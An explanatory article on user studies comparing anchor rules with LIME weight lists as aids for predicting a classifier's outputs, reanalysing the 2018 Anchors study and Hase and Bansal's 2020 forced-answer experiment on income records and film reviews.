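# User studies of rule-based and linear-weight explanations: which helps people predict a model?

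## Rules, weights and the task of predicting a model

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of outputs, such as a film review to "positive" or "negative", or a loan to "repaid" or "default". Machine learning produces classifiers from example data, and the most accurate ones are often too complex for a person to follow. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which are separate programs that briefly describe what an output depended on. Some produce rule explanations, which are if-then statements that give conditions under which the classifier produces a certain output. Others produce weight explanations, which give each feature of the input a signed number. The reader adds these numbers to get a score for or against an output.

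Experimenters compare the two forms by asking people to predict a classifier's output on new inputs, and their results conflict. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, reported that students predicted faster and with higher precision when they had rules. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a more tightly controlled test and found a clear benefit from weights on tabular data, but none from rules. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) have since modelled how people reason with each form.

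### One record, two explanations

Many of these experiments use the Adult data set, a public collection of records about individuals. Each record lists a person's age, education, marital status, working hours and similar attributes, and the classifier predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. Seldon's *Anchor explanations for income prediction*, a software tutorial, includes the record of a separated woman for whom the classifier predicts $50,000 or less. The tutorial's explanation is a rule of the type that Ribeiro and his co-authors named an anchor:

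IF marital status = separated AND sex = female, THEN predict $50,000 or less.

A reader checks the rule's conditions one at a time. The person in the record is separated and female, so the rule applies and gives the prediction. The reader can ignore her age, education and everything else in the record.

A weight explanation of the same output is an itemized sum. The best-known method for producing such explanations is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Hase and Bansal showed participants five features with a weight for each, a baseline (the intercept of the linear model behind the list), the sum of the weights and the total. The table follows that layout but omits the sum of the weights. Its weights are illustrative, as are the woman's degree, long hours and lack of capital gains. The total estimates the probability that the classifier assigns to an income above $50,000,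 so a total under 0.5 means a prediction of $50,000 or less. The right-hand column applies the same list to a second woman, who is married but otherwise identical.

| Line of the explanation | Separated woman | Married woman |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Marital status: separated | −0.20 | does not apply |
| Capital gain: none | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Sex: female | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Education: bachelor's degree | +0.12 | +0.12 |
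| Hours per week: over 45 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The married woman does not meet the rule's first condition, so the rule gives the reader no prediction for her. This does not mean that the classifier will predict a high income. *Anchors*, a documentation page for the software library Alibi, describes anchors as "locally sufficient conditions", and when a sufficient condition is not met, the classifier may predict either outcome.

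The weights do give a prediction for her of 0.46, just on the low-income side. But the list has no entry for "married". It only distinguishes "separated" from "not separated", so a widow and a woman who never married would also get 0.46, whatever the classifier predicts for them. The list also doesn't show whether the sum still approximates the classifier's output once marital status has changed.

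The rule also leaves some uncertainty about the cases it covers. Suppose a third woman is separated and has a large capital gain. The anchor still gives $50,000 or less, and it holds for most separated women, but a reader who suspects she is an exception can't use the rule to check.

### What makes a rule an anchor

Let f be the classifier, x the input whose output needs explaining, and A a set of conditions, with A(x) = 1 when x meets all of them. The method generates altered versions of x, written z, from a perturbation distribution D. For tabular data it keeps the attributes named in the rule fixed and fills in the rest of the row from other records. The rule A is an anchor for x if

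A(x) = 1 and E[1(f(z) = f(x))] ≥ τ, with z drawn from D(z | A).

The indicator 1(f(z) = f(x)) equals 1 when the classifier gives the altered input the same output as the original, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value over altered inputs that satisfy the rule is the share that keep the original output, called the rule's precision. Ribeiro and colleagues set the precision threshold τ at 0.95. Since a program can only estimate precision by sampling, their method guarantees with high probability that a rule meets the threshold.

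Rule coverage is the share of inputs drawn from D that satisfy the rule's conditions, or E[A(z)]. Seldon reports a coverage of 0.18 and a precision of 0.95 for the rule about separated women, so the rule applies to 18% of inputs and is right for 95% of those.

A rule that lists every attribute of x is always precise enough to be an anchor, but it applies to almost nobody else, so the method looks for the qualifying rule with the largest coverage. That coverage can still be tiny. KServe's *Anchors Tabular Explanation for Income Prediction* gives a rule for people who have never married and work for a state government, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of about 0.015. Records near the classifier's decision boundary, where small changes flip the output, are the hardest to anchor. In one example from the 2018 paper, the classifier put the probability of a high income at 0.57, and the anchor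 needed nine conditions for a record with twelve attributes.

Sometimes the search finds no useful anchor. For a man with a predicted income above $50,000, Seldon's program found no rule that met the threshold. The best rule it found had seven conditions, a precision of 0.71 and a coverage of 0.05. The tutorial attributes the failure to the data, because only about a quarter of the records belong to high earners and the altered inputs therefore mostly resemble low earners. A rule's precision thus depends on the distribution that supplies the altered inputs as well as on the classifier.

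### Where the weights come from

LIME fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs around one input. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, the program makes many altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on each and records the probability that comes back. It then selects at most K features and chooses their weights to minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

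where f(z) is the classifier's probability for a copy z, z′ is a list of zeros and ones recording which of the original features the copy retains, and g(z′) is the linear model's total for those features. The factor π(z) shrinks with distance from the original, so close copies count for more. The linear model is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex one, and its weights are what the reader sees.

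Because g is a plain sum, it can fall outside the range 0 to 1, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes of the method. This happened in an explanation shown to users in Hase and Bansal's study, where the baseline and weights for one film review added up to 1.04, which cannot be a probability. Forcing the total into that range would fix this, but the weights would then no longer add up directly to changes in probability, and the list would be harder to read.

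A larger difficulty for prediction is that a surrogate's fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the classifier, can be high near one input and low elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the classifier behaves very irregularly even close to the input, no faithful linear explanation may exist. The perturbation distribution determines which neighbourhood counts as local, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, class it among the mathematical choices that users rarely see. Anchors also depend on such a distribution, but readers can see from an anchor's conditions where it applies, and a list of weights doesn't include this information.

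### Prediction as a test of understanding

Rule precision and fidelity are both measured without human participants. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) criticised researchers' tendency to declare a class of models interpretable without testing the claim, then optimise within that class. They proposed several experiments in which people perform simplified tasks. Two of these became the standard tests of simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's outputs.

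In forward simulation, participants receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even when the model is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, participants receive an input, the model's output and an explanation, and say what change to the input would produce a different output. Rawshan and colleagues use this version, asking which attribute to change. Hase and Bansal instead edited the input themselves and asked participants to predict the new output, because free-form edits are harder to collect at scale.

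Prediction is a useful measure because it has right answers. People can like an explanation, or feel that they have understood it, without being able to use it. Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2018 that someone who feels sure about what a model will do, but is often wrong, hardly understands it. Correct predictions are weaker evidence that someone does understand the model. A participant may correctly guess that a model will predict a high income for a graduate who works long hours by relying on general knowledge instead of the explanation. A good score is therefore evidence for an explanation only if it is higher than the score people get without one.

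Some experiments let participants decline to answer, which complicates scoring. In the 2018 study, they could select "I don't know". Human precision is the share of a participant's predictions that are right, counting only the items they chose to answer, and perceived coverage is the share of items they answered. These measures differ from rule precision and rule coverage. Rule coverage depends on the rule and the distribution of inputs, whereas perceived coverage depends on where a person felt able to predict, which may include inputs that the rule does not cover. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) had earlier included a third measure alongside these two, the effort of either interpreting the explanation or making each prediction.

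Suppose one participant answers four items out of ten and gets all four right, while another answers nine and gets six right. The first has a human precision of 100% and a perceived coverage of 40%. The second has a precision of 67% and a coverage of 90%, with two more correct answers. Which of them understood the model better depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a blank.

### When the explanation contains the answer

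Forward simulation is flawed if participants see an explanation of the same input whose output they must predict, because the explanation can reveal the answer. One of the LIME displays from Hase and Bansal's study, for a review calling a film about teenage boys "cynical and serious", lists a baseline of 0.54, five weights that sum to −0.13, and a total of 0.41. A participant could tell from the total alone that the classifier's output was negative. Anchors reveal the output just as clearly, since the THEN part names it. Hase and Bansal point to three earlier studies that used the same items for explanation and prediction.

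The remedy is to explain some inputs and test participants on others, as Ribeiro's team also did in 2018. In the counterfactual task, participants may know the output for the original input because they are asked about an edited version. Both designs require participants to apply an explanation of one input to another, which is hard when the method describes the model's behavior only near a single input.

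One counterfactual item from the 2020 study shows how both rules and weights can fail to predict a model's output. The classifier had rated a review as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The edit replaced that word with "teary" and made two other substitutions, so the anchor no longer applied and gave no prediction. The LIME list had a baseline of 0.91 and five weights all smaller than 0.04, which strongly suggested that the output would stay positive, but the classifier switched to negative.

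### Why either form might win

Ribeiro and colleagues expected rules to help people predict a model better than weights do, partly because checking a rule's conditions takes no arithmetic. The conditions also show where the rule stops applying, whereas readers of a weight list must judge whether a new input is close enough to the one explained, and may keep using the weights where they no longer hold. Rules can also express combinations. One of the researchers' classifiers labels a review positive when "not" and "bad" appear together, which a single weight for each word represents poorly.

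Weight lists could also be expected to help more than rules, because a rule leaves some inputs out, while a weight list produces a total for every input and shows the direction in which each listed feature pushes. This should matter most in counterfactual tasks. An anchor implies that an edit that changes the output will nearly always have to break one of its conditions, but it does not identify which condition to break or what value to use instead. A large negative weight at least suggests which feature to change first. Ribeiro's team partly agreed, acknowledging that a LIME explanation may be preferable near a decision boundary, where anchors have many conditions and cover few inputs.

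How an experiment treats inputs that a rule doesn't cover can bias the comparison between the two expectations. A reader who has only the rule about separated women has no prediction for 82 of every 100 inputs. Those 82 don't lower human precision if participants can answer "I don't know", but the reader has to guess on all of them under forced answers, where participants must predict on every item.

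## The 2018 Anchors study

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict the outputs of several models, first without explanations and then with anchors or LIME. The students could choose "I don't know" instead of making a prediction. With anchors, they worked faster and nearly all their predictions were correct, but they made far fewer predictions than with LIME. Which type of explanation helped more therefore depends on how heavily the scoring penalizes "I don't know".

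### The criteria behind the experiment

The study's three measures, precision, perceived coverage and effort, come from *Nothing Else Matters*, the 2016 paper that introduced anchors under the name aLIME, for "anchor LIME". In that paper, Ribeiro and colleagues called high precision and low effort "de-facto requirements", because they saw little point in an explanation that misleads people or is too complex to follow. They were more flexible about coverage, accepting that an explanation of one output would leave many inputs out because it describes only part of the model's behavior.

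The 2016 search for rules reflected the same priorities. It chose the shortest rule that met a precision threshold, using the number of conditions as a proxy for effort. It did not yet look for the rule with the largest coverage.

The 2016 paper tested the idea only in computer simulations. Simulating a reader of anchors is easy because a rule's conditions determine where it applies. For LIME, the researchers had to choose how far from the explained input a simulated reader would keep using the weights. They acknowledged that only experiments with people could show how real readers of LIME behave, though they expected readers of anchors to match the simulation. They ran such an experiment in 2018.

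### What the students did

All 26 participants had taken a machine-learning course or were taking one, so they knew terms such as "model", "prediction" and "cross validation". They worked with two tables of records and then two images.

One of the tables is the Adult data set, for which the model predicts whether a person's income is high or low. The other, which the paper abbreviates to "rcdv", describes people released from prison in North Carolina, and the model predicts whether each will be rearrested. One of the paper's anchors for this data is the rule that a person with no prior offences, no prison violations and a crime that was not against property will not be rearrested.

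On each table, a student went through three rounds:

1. The student browsed ten of the model's predictions without explanations, then predicted its output for ten other records.
2. The student saw one explanation, either an anchor or a LIME list, and predicted ten more outputs.
3. The student saw two explanations of the same type and predicted another ten.

The student then repeated the procedure on the other table with the other type of explanation, so each student used anchors on one table and LIME on the other.

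The image task used a visual question-answering model, which takes an image and a written question and picks an answer. The explanations concerned the words of the question, while the image stayed the same. The model could give 1,000 different answers, but the researchers limited the choices to the five most common to avoid overloading the screen. Students predicted the model's answers to 20 questions before seeing an explanation and 20 after. Half saw a LIME explanation for the first image and an anchor for the second, and the other half saw the reverse.

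Common sense is a poor guide to such a model. In an example elsewhere in the paper, a different model answers questions about a picture of a dog, and the anchor for one of its answers is the word "What". The model answers "dog" even to "What floor is featured in this picture?" A reader who knows the rule can predict this, but others would probably expect a type of floor.

The two types of explanation were similar in size, with at most five weights in a LIME explanation and one to five conditions in an anchor. The researchers told students to make a prediction only if they were very confident and otherwise to select "I don't know". The researchers then computed human precision, perceived coverage and the time per prediction.

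### Results

The table gives all the published averages. "None" refers to the first round, before any explanations.

| Items | Explanations seen | Human precision (%) | Perceived coverage (%) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 54.8 | 79.6 | 29.8 ± 14 |
| Income | One LIME list | 68.3 | 89.2 | 28.5 ± 10 |
| Income | One anchor | 100.0 | 43.1 | 13.0 ± 4 |
| Income | Two LIME lists | 89.9 | 78.5 | 37.8 ± 20 |
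| Income | Two anchors | 87.4 | 62.3 | 10.5 ± 3 |
| Rearrest | None | 83.1 | 63.5 | 35.7 ± 26 |
| Rearrest | One LIME list | 98.1 | 55.4 | 24.6 ± 6 |
| Rearrest | One anchor | 97.8 | 24.6 | 14.4 ± 5 |
| Rearrest | Two LIME lists | 72.9 | 63.1 | 24.4 ± 7 |
| Rearrest | Two anchors | 95.8 | 45.4 | 19.2 ± 10 |
| First image | None | 61.5 | 39.8 | 18.7 ± 20 |
| First image | LIME | 57.5 | 71.5 | 8.6 ± 3 |
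| First image | Anchor | 93.0 | 31.9 | 5.4 ± 2 |
| Second image | None | 68.4 | 30.8 | 13.9 ± 20 |
| Second image | LIME | 76.3 | 54.2 | 11.1 ± 8 |
| Second image | Anchor | 98.9 | 27.3 | 3.7 ± 1 |

The study compares anchors with LIME six times, twice on each tabular dataset and once on each image. Users' precision with anchors was at least 93% in five of the six comparisons. With LIME it ranged from 57.5% to 98.1%, and on the first image it was lower than with no explanation.

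LIME had higher precision than anchors in two comparisons. In one of them, after one explanation on the rearrest data, LIME led by only 98.1% to 97.8%. The coverage figures imply that the LIME group answered 72 of its 130 items and the anchor group 32, so a single answer would change either group's precision by more than this 0.3-point gap.

In the other case, income with two explanations, precision with anchors fell from 100% to 87.4%, against 89.9% for LIME. Anchors have to hold for at least 95% of the inputs they cover, so students who applied their two rules only where the conditions were met should have made about four mistakes in their 81 answers. The students actually made about ten. Some of them may have answered for records that neither rule covered, or the test records may have included an unusual number of exceptions.

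Between rounds, a second LIME list raised precision by 22 points on the income data and lowered it by 25 on the rearrest data. Nothing about weight lists in general would lead one to expect both changes. Each result depends on one or two explained records and ten test items per student, so a list that happens to suit the test items will look much better than one that doesn't. The paper does not say how the researchers chose the records to explain.

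Students with anchors answered fewer items than students with LIME in all six comparisons, and fewer than the whole group had answered before seeing any explanation. On the rearrest data, coverage (the share of items answered) fell from 63.5% to 24.6% after one anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues interpret this as anchors working as intended, because the students knew to select "I don't know" when the rule did not apply. This interpretation is plausible given the high precision, but the published figures cannot confirm it because they do not separate items that met a rule's conditions from items that did not.

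Students with one anchor answered 43% of the items, although the average anchor in the paper's computer simulations applied to only about a tenth of the income records. The researchers may have shown them unusually broad rules. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues found that two anchors selected for their joint coverage applied to 65% of the income data, close to the 62.3% of items that students answered with two anchors. If the students did see such rules, the results show how anchors perform when someone has picked good ones, and students given a rule for an arbitrary record would leave more items blank. Alternatively, students may have used the rule to make predictions about records it didn't cover.

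Students made predictions faster with anchors in every comparison, taking between a fifth and nearly three quarters less time. Part of the saving could come from "I don't know" answers, which students could select as soon as they saw that a condition failed. The paper does not state whether the average times include these answers.

If the average times include items that students left blank, dividing each average by the share of items students got right gives the seconds spent per right answer. On the income data with one explanation, this is about 30 seconds with an anchor and 47 with LIME. Anchors are faster by this measure in five of the six comparisons. The exception is the rearrest data with one explanation, where anchors take 60 seconds and LIME takes 45. If the averages exclude blanks, anchors are faster in all six. The finding that rules are quicker to use therefore holds up better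 than the finding about precision.

In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and 24 said that anchors would make them more precise. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but were more precise with anchors. At least three students must have expected anchors to make them more precise without preferring them, so precision was not all they wanted from an explanation. Many commented that applying a rule was easier than combining weights, especially with more than one explanation on the screen, and they felt more confident in their predictions with anchors.

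### If blanks became guesses

In the abstract, Ribeiro and colleagues state that anchors let people predict a model's behavior with less effort and higher precision than they could with linear explanations or no explanation. They do not mention there that people also predicted less often with anchors.

Multiplying precision by coverage gives the share of all items that a group got right. With one LIME list on the income data, students answered 89.2% of the items and were right on 68.3% of those, so for every 100 items they got 61 right, got 28 wrong and left 11 blank. With one anchor, they got 43 right, got none wrong and left 57 blank.

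Under forced answers, students would have had to put something in place of the blanks. If they had guessed at random, their expected accuracy would have been

p · c + g · (1 − c)

where p is human precision, c is perceived coverage and g is the chance that a random guess is right. That chance is 0.5 on the tables, which have two possible outputs, and 0.2 on the images, which have five possible answers.

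The figures below were calculated from the averages published by Ribeiro and colleagues, who did not do this calculation themselves. Because of rounding, one set of three adds up to 101. The last column gives the penalty for a wrong answer above which anchors score higher, if a right answer earns one point and a blank earns nothing.

| Comparison | LIME: right / wrong / blank | Anchor: right / wrong / blank | LIME accuracy with guesses (%) | Anchor accuracy with guesses (%) | Break-even cost of a mistake |
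|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 61 / 28 / 11 | 43 / 0 / 57 | 66 | 72 | 0.63 |
| Income, two explanations | 71 / 8 / 22 | 54 / 8 / 38 | 81 | 73 | Over 50 |
| Rearrest, one explanation | 54 / 1 / 45 | 24 / 1 / 75 | 77 | 62 | Over 50 |
| Rearrest, two explanations | 46 / 17 / 37 | 43 / 2 / 55 | 64 | 71 | 0.17 |
| First image | 41 / 30 / 29 | 30 / 2 / 68 | 47 | 43 | 0.41 |
| Second image | 41 / 13 / 46 | 27 / 0 / 73 | 51 | 42 | 1.14 |

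Anchors had higher precision than LIME in four of the six comparisons. When the same students' answers are rescored with random guesses in place of the blanks, LIME has higher accuracy in four of the six.

On the rearrest data, students did worse on this measure after seeing one anchor than with no explanation. Before seeing any explanation, they got about 53 items in 100 right and 11 wrong. Their accuracy with guesses was 71%, and it fell to 62% with the anchor because they lost more than half of their right answers while avoiding almost all of their earlier mistakes.

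The recalculation is approximate for two reasons. The first is that the researchers probably computed each student's precision and then averaged over students. If the LIME group answered 72 items on the rearrest data, 70 right answers would give a precision of 97.2% and 71 would give 98.6%, but the published figure is 98.1%. Multiplying average precision by average coverage gives the exact share of right answers only if the two are unrelated across students. If students who answered more items tended to be less precise, the true number of right answers is lower than the number calculated from the table.

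The other approximation, random guessing, probably understates how well anchors would do. Students who have to answer will use whatever they know, and the first round on the rearrest data shows that they knew a good deal without any explanation. This knowledge would help both groups, but the anchor group would use it more often because it left more blanks. Its blanks were probably also easier on average, because many were of a type that the LIME group felt able to answer.

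This matters more in some comparisons than in others. On the first image, anchors would match LIME if both groups got 29% of their blanks right instead of 20%, which seems plausible. On the second image, both groups would need to get 53% right, and on the two tabular comparisons where LIME leads, they would need to get nearly all of them right. LIME's lead is therefore solid in those two tabular comparisons, likely but not certain on the second image, and doubtful on the first.

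### What a mistake costs

Filling in blanks with random guesses implies a penalty for mistakes. On items with two possible outputs, it ranks the groups in the same order as a scoring rule in which a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one point and a blank earns nothing. With five possible answers, the implied penalty is only a quarter of a point, since a guesser is wrong four times for every time he is right. The penalty is therefore smaller on the images than on the tables, which helps LIME on the images. If a mistake lost a full point everywhere, anchors would win on the first image, and each form of explanation would lead in three comparisons.

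Averaged over all six comparisons, students with LIME got 52% of items right and 16% wrong, while students with anchors got 37% right and 2% wrong. Per 100 items, students with LIME gave 15 more right answers and 14 more wrong ones, about the split that coin flips would produce. On this average, anchors are preferable if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, and LIME is preferable otherwise.

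If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, students working on the income data with one explanation average 0.43 points per item with an anchor and 0.61 − 0.28k with LIME. Anchors score higher when k is above about 0.63, so they can lead even if a mistake counts for less than a right answer.

In many uses of explanations, mistakes do that much harm. A loan officer who knows that she can't predict how a model will treat an applicant can take some time to run the model and find out. If she is wrongly sure of the output, she has no reason to check, and she may give the applicant bad advice.

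Letting people abstain also shows whether they know the limits of what they have learned. In the first round on the income data, students were confident enough to answer 80% of the items but got 55% of those right, barely better than chance. When people must answer every item, a correct guess looks the same as a well-founded prediction. If the explanation covers few inputs, most of their answers are guesses, which add noise to the score.

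But precision alone can mislead, because an explanation could raise it just by making people answer "I don't know" more often, without teaching them anything about the model. Hase and Bansal removed that option from their own test for a similar reason. They did not want their measure to favour "overly niche explanations", meaning ones that apply to very few inputs.

The instruction to answer only when very confident also works differently for the two kinds of explanation. A student with an anchor can abstain whenever a condition fails, while a student with a weight list must decide how large a total justifies an answer. Two equally cautious students could therefore leave very different numbers of questions blank. As a result, the study compares precision at very different levels of coverage, 43% against 89% in one case, and people tend to be more precise when they answer only the items they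 are surest of.

The study could have separated these effects by having students predict every output and rate their confidence each time. The researchers could then have compared the groups' precision on, say, the 40% of items each group was most confident about, as well as their accuracy on all items. The study instead let students answer "I don't know", so it measured only one point on each group's trade-off between precision and coverage.

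The study's first author later gave coverage more weight. Ribeiro's doctoral thesis, *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning* (2018), presents the same experiment and table, but adds that precision trades off against coverage and that the choice between LIME and anchors depends on which matters more in a given setting. The thesis calls high precision and clear coverage "desirable" for explanations of a model's local behavior, while the conference paper calls them "crucial". The thesis also says that a LIME explanation "is to be preferred" for inputs near a decision boundary, while the paper says that it "may be preferred".

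The thesis slightly overstates LIME's results in two places. Ribeiro writes that precision was better with LIME than with no explanation everywhere except on the first image, but the table contains a second exception. On the rearrest data, precision was 72.9% with two LIME lists, against 83.1% in the first round, which had no explanations. He also writes that coverage was generally higher with LIME than with anchors or no explanation. It was higher than with anchors in all six comparisons, but higher than with no explanation in only three.

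### No group without explanations

The experiment had no group that went through all the rounds without explanations. Its "None" rows come from the same students at an earlier stage, so any improvement over those rows could have causes other than the explanations. By the second round, students had already practised on ten records. They had also seen more of the model's behavior, because each explanation came with the record it explained and the model's output for that record. The researchers also drew ten new random records for each test, and some sets may have been easier than others.

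Judging by the times, practice seems to have played a part. On the rearrest data, the average time per prediction fell from 35.7 seconds to 24.6 after students received a list of LIME weights. One would expect the list to slow them down, since it gave them more to read and some arithmetic to do, so greater familiarity with the records is a likelier cause of the drop. With anchors the average fell further, to 14.4 seconds. Only the difference between the LIME and anchor times can count as evidence about the form of explanation.

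A proper control group would see the same records and outputs without the explanations. Hase and Bansal wrote in 2020 that no earlier evaluation of this type had included one. This weakens the claim that anchors or LIME help people more than plain examples do. On the income data, precision rose from 54.8% to 68.3% with one LIME list, but practice and an easier set of records might produce a rise of that size. The rise to 100% with one anchor is harder to explain this way, although students also answered about half as many items.

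Practice is much less of a problem for the comparison between anchors and LIME, because both groups had the same amount. But the comparison is small, with 13 students against 13 others on each table. The published first-round averages combine all 26, so they would not show whether the students who used LIME on the income data were less careful from the start than those who used anchors. The paper reports significance tests against the anchor results, but it does not name the test or give confidence intervals for precision or coverage.

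Some of the differences are probably too large to be due to chance. On the first image, for example, the LIME group gave about 79 wrong answers to 260 questions and the anchor group about 6. Other differences could easily have gone the other way with a different 13 students or a different explained record, especially those that depend on the 32 answers students gave with one anchor on the rearrest data. One more mistake there would lower the share of right answers by three points.

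## The 2020 test with forced answers and balanced items

In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested LIME, anchors and three other methods on income records and film reviews, and participants had to predict an output for every item. On the income records, LIME raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points and anchors by about 5. On the reviews, neither raised it by more than 2 points. Each group had only a few people, so chance could easily produce the gap between LIME and anchors on the income records.

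### Four design choices

Hase and Bansal kept the inputs they explained separate from the inputs on which participants had to predict the model's output, so that an explanation could not reveal the answer. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) describes a task without this separation. Participants see only the pieces of a document that an explanation method has selected as evidence, and guess which class the model predicted.

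The researchers also measured how much participants learned from examples alone. Someone who reads 16 income records next to the model's outputs may notice that most people with a predicted high income are married. If the experimenter only tests people after they have seen explanations, what they learned from the examples is counted as an effect of the explanations. Participants therefore studied examples without explanations and made predictions, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again.

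Another problem is that anyone who knows the right answers can easily predict a model that is usually correct. The income model in the 2020 study was right for 83.5% of test records and the review model for 80.9% of test reviews. On a random sample of records, a participant who could tell what each person really earned would score about 83% without knowing anything about the model. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, similarly notes that if a model often gives correct answers, an explanation can help people predict it even when the explanation method uses no information about the model's internals.

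Hase and Bansal therefore chose test items so that true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives were equally common. The model got half of these items wrong, so predicting the true label was right only half the time. Predicting "high income" for everyone was also right half the time. The screening test checked that participants understood this. Researchers still balance items by model correctness. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) did so in tests that used language models in place of human participants.

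Balancing does not remove every shortcut, because people can make the same mistakes as the model. For example, both the model and a participant may wrongly predict a high income for a married graduate who works long hours but earns little. The participant then gets the item right without having learned anything about the model. Poché and colleagues point out that a score of 0.7 on balanced items requires agreeing with the model on at least 40% of its errors. On several data sets, their language models scored above 0.7 after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the classes. Hase and Bansal's participants averaged 69.7% in the forward test before they saw any explanations, so they must have agreed with the model on at least 39% of its errors. They may have learned this from the examples or started with assumptions that led to the same errors.

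Balancing also makes the test less like ordinary use. About 17% of the income model's outputs are wrong, but errors made up 50% of the test items. The changes in accuracy are therefore most informative about cases where the model is wrong, and a method might help more or less on a typical batch of records.

Finally, participants could not answer "I don't know", so a method could not score well by covering only a few inputs. In their talk on the study, Hase and Bansal say it would also be acceptable to let participants abstain but penalize them for it.

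### The forward test

The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's output but no explanation.
2. They predicted the model's output for 32 new inputs, or 16 if they were short of time.
3. They went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

Participants had to predict from memory, without looking at the examples. Everyone working with the same type of data saw the same examples and test items, so no method could benefit from easier items.

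Some of the improvement in the last phase could come from repetition, although Hase and Bansal write that it can only come from the explanations. By then, participants had also read the examples twice and already thought about each test item. The study didn't include a group that repeated all four phases without explanations, so it didn't measure how much repetition helps. As in 2018, the baseline is an earlier score from the same people, but here the examples and test items stayed the same.

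Repetition seems to have mattered little in the forward test. The average change across the five methods, weighted by number of responses, was −0.1 points. If practice did raise scores, the explanations must have lowered them by about as much.

### The counterfactual test

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true label, the model's output and an edited version of the input, then predicted the model's output for the edited version. They did this for 32 inputs, or 16 if time was short. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original output beside each input, so this test relied much less on memory.

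Half the edits had to change the model's output and half had to leave it the same. For each edit, a program generated 10,000 altered versions of the input and picked one at random from those with the required output. For an income record, the program changed one to three attributes to random new values. For a review, it replaced up to five words, using words of similar meaning or use where possible.

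In one item, the model had rated the original review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. The edited review read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which the edit kept, and a weight of −0.23 to "sucks", which the edit replaced with a similar word. A reader of these weights would expect the output to stay positive, and it did. Among participants with LIME or one of the other methods, correct answers rose from three out of six to five out of six.

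Anchors can also be useful here, even though they give no prediction when an edit breaks a condition. A participant could predict "same output" if the edit leaves every condition intact and "different output" if it breaks one. Suppose a record has twelve attributes, the anchor has two conditions, and the model always gives the stated output when they hold. Every edit that changes the output must then break a condition, so the participant predicts all the changed outputs correctly. A random edit of one to three attributes leaves both conditions intact about 69% of the time, so the participant predicts at least 69% of the unchanged outputs correctly. With equal numbers of changed and unchanged outputs, overall accuracy is at least 84%.

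With nine conditions, the same calculation guarantees only 55%, because nearly every edit breaks at least one condition. An anchor's usefulness in this test therefore depends heavily on its length. Real anchors also have exceptions, which may be more common among the unusual records that random edits can produce. Participants with anchors averaged about 69% on this test over both types of data. They may have had long anchors, or they may not have thought of this strategy.

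### Participants and groups

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and tested them in person. Two failed the screening test, and the researchers excluded one more for finishing implausibly fast. Ten of the remaining 29 came back for another test with a different explanation method and the other type of data. The 39 tests produced 2,166 responses, 1,103 from the forward test and 1,063 from the counterfactual test.

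Five methods and two types of data made ten conditions. The researchers assigned people to conditions at random until each had at least three full tests, then assigned the remaining participants to the composite method, described below. The result for LIME on income records comes from 179 responses. Three people answering all 64 items across both parts would have given 192, so the group probably had three or four members.

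The other three methods are neither simple rules nor simple weight lists:

- The prototype method uses a model that classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples. Participants saw the most similar example and the features that mattered most to the match.
- The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that leads from the input to a version with the opposite output.
- The composite method combines LIME, an anchor, a prototype and the edits that flip the output in one display.

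The prototype group predicted a different model from the one the LIME and anchor groups predicted, although the two models had similar accuracy. The prototype group's results therefore reflect both the explanations and how predictable its model was.

### Changes in accuracy

The table shows the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points, with the half-width of the 95% interval. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both types of data.

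| Method | Income records | Film reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +1.68 ± 10.07 | +3.68 ± 9.67 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −1.93 ± 13.25 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
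| Composite | +0.33 ± 10.30 | +3.80 ± 11.09 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |
| Average accuracy before explanations | 70.74% | 62.67% | 69.71% | 63.13% |

Only two of the twenty changes are statistically significant at the 5% level: LIME on income records (p = .014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = .032). For anchors on income records, p is .234. Hase and Bansal say that LIME improved both forward and counterfactual prediction on tabular data, but they published results by type of data and by test, not for each combination, so their figures do not show how LIME did in the forward test on income records alone.

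A p-value of .014 is also weaker evidence when it is the best of several results. If no method had any effect on either type of data, the chance that at least one of ten independent comparisons would give a p-value of .014 or lower is about 13%. The result for LIME is promising but could still be due to chance.

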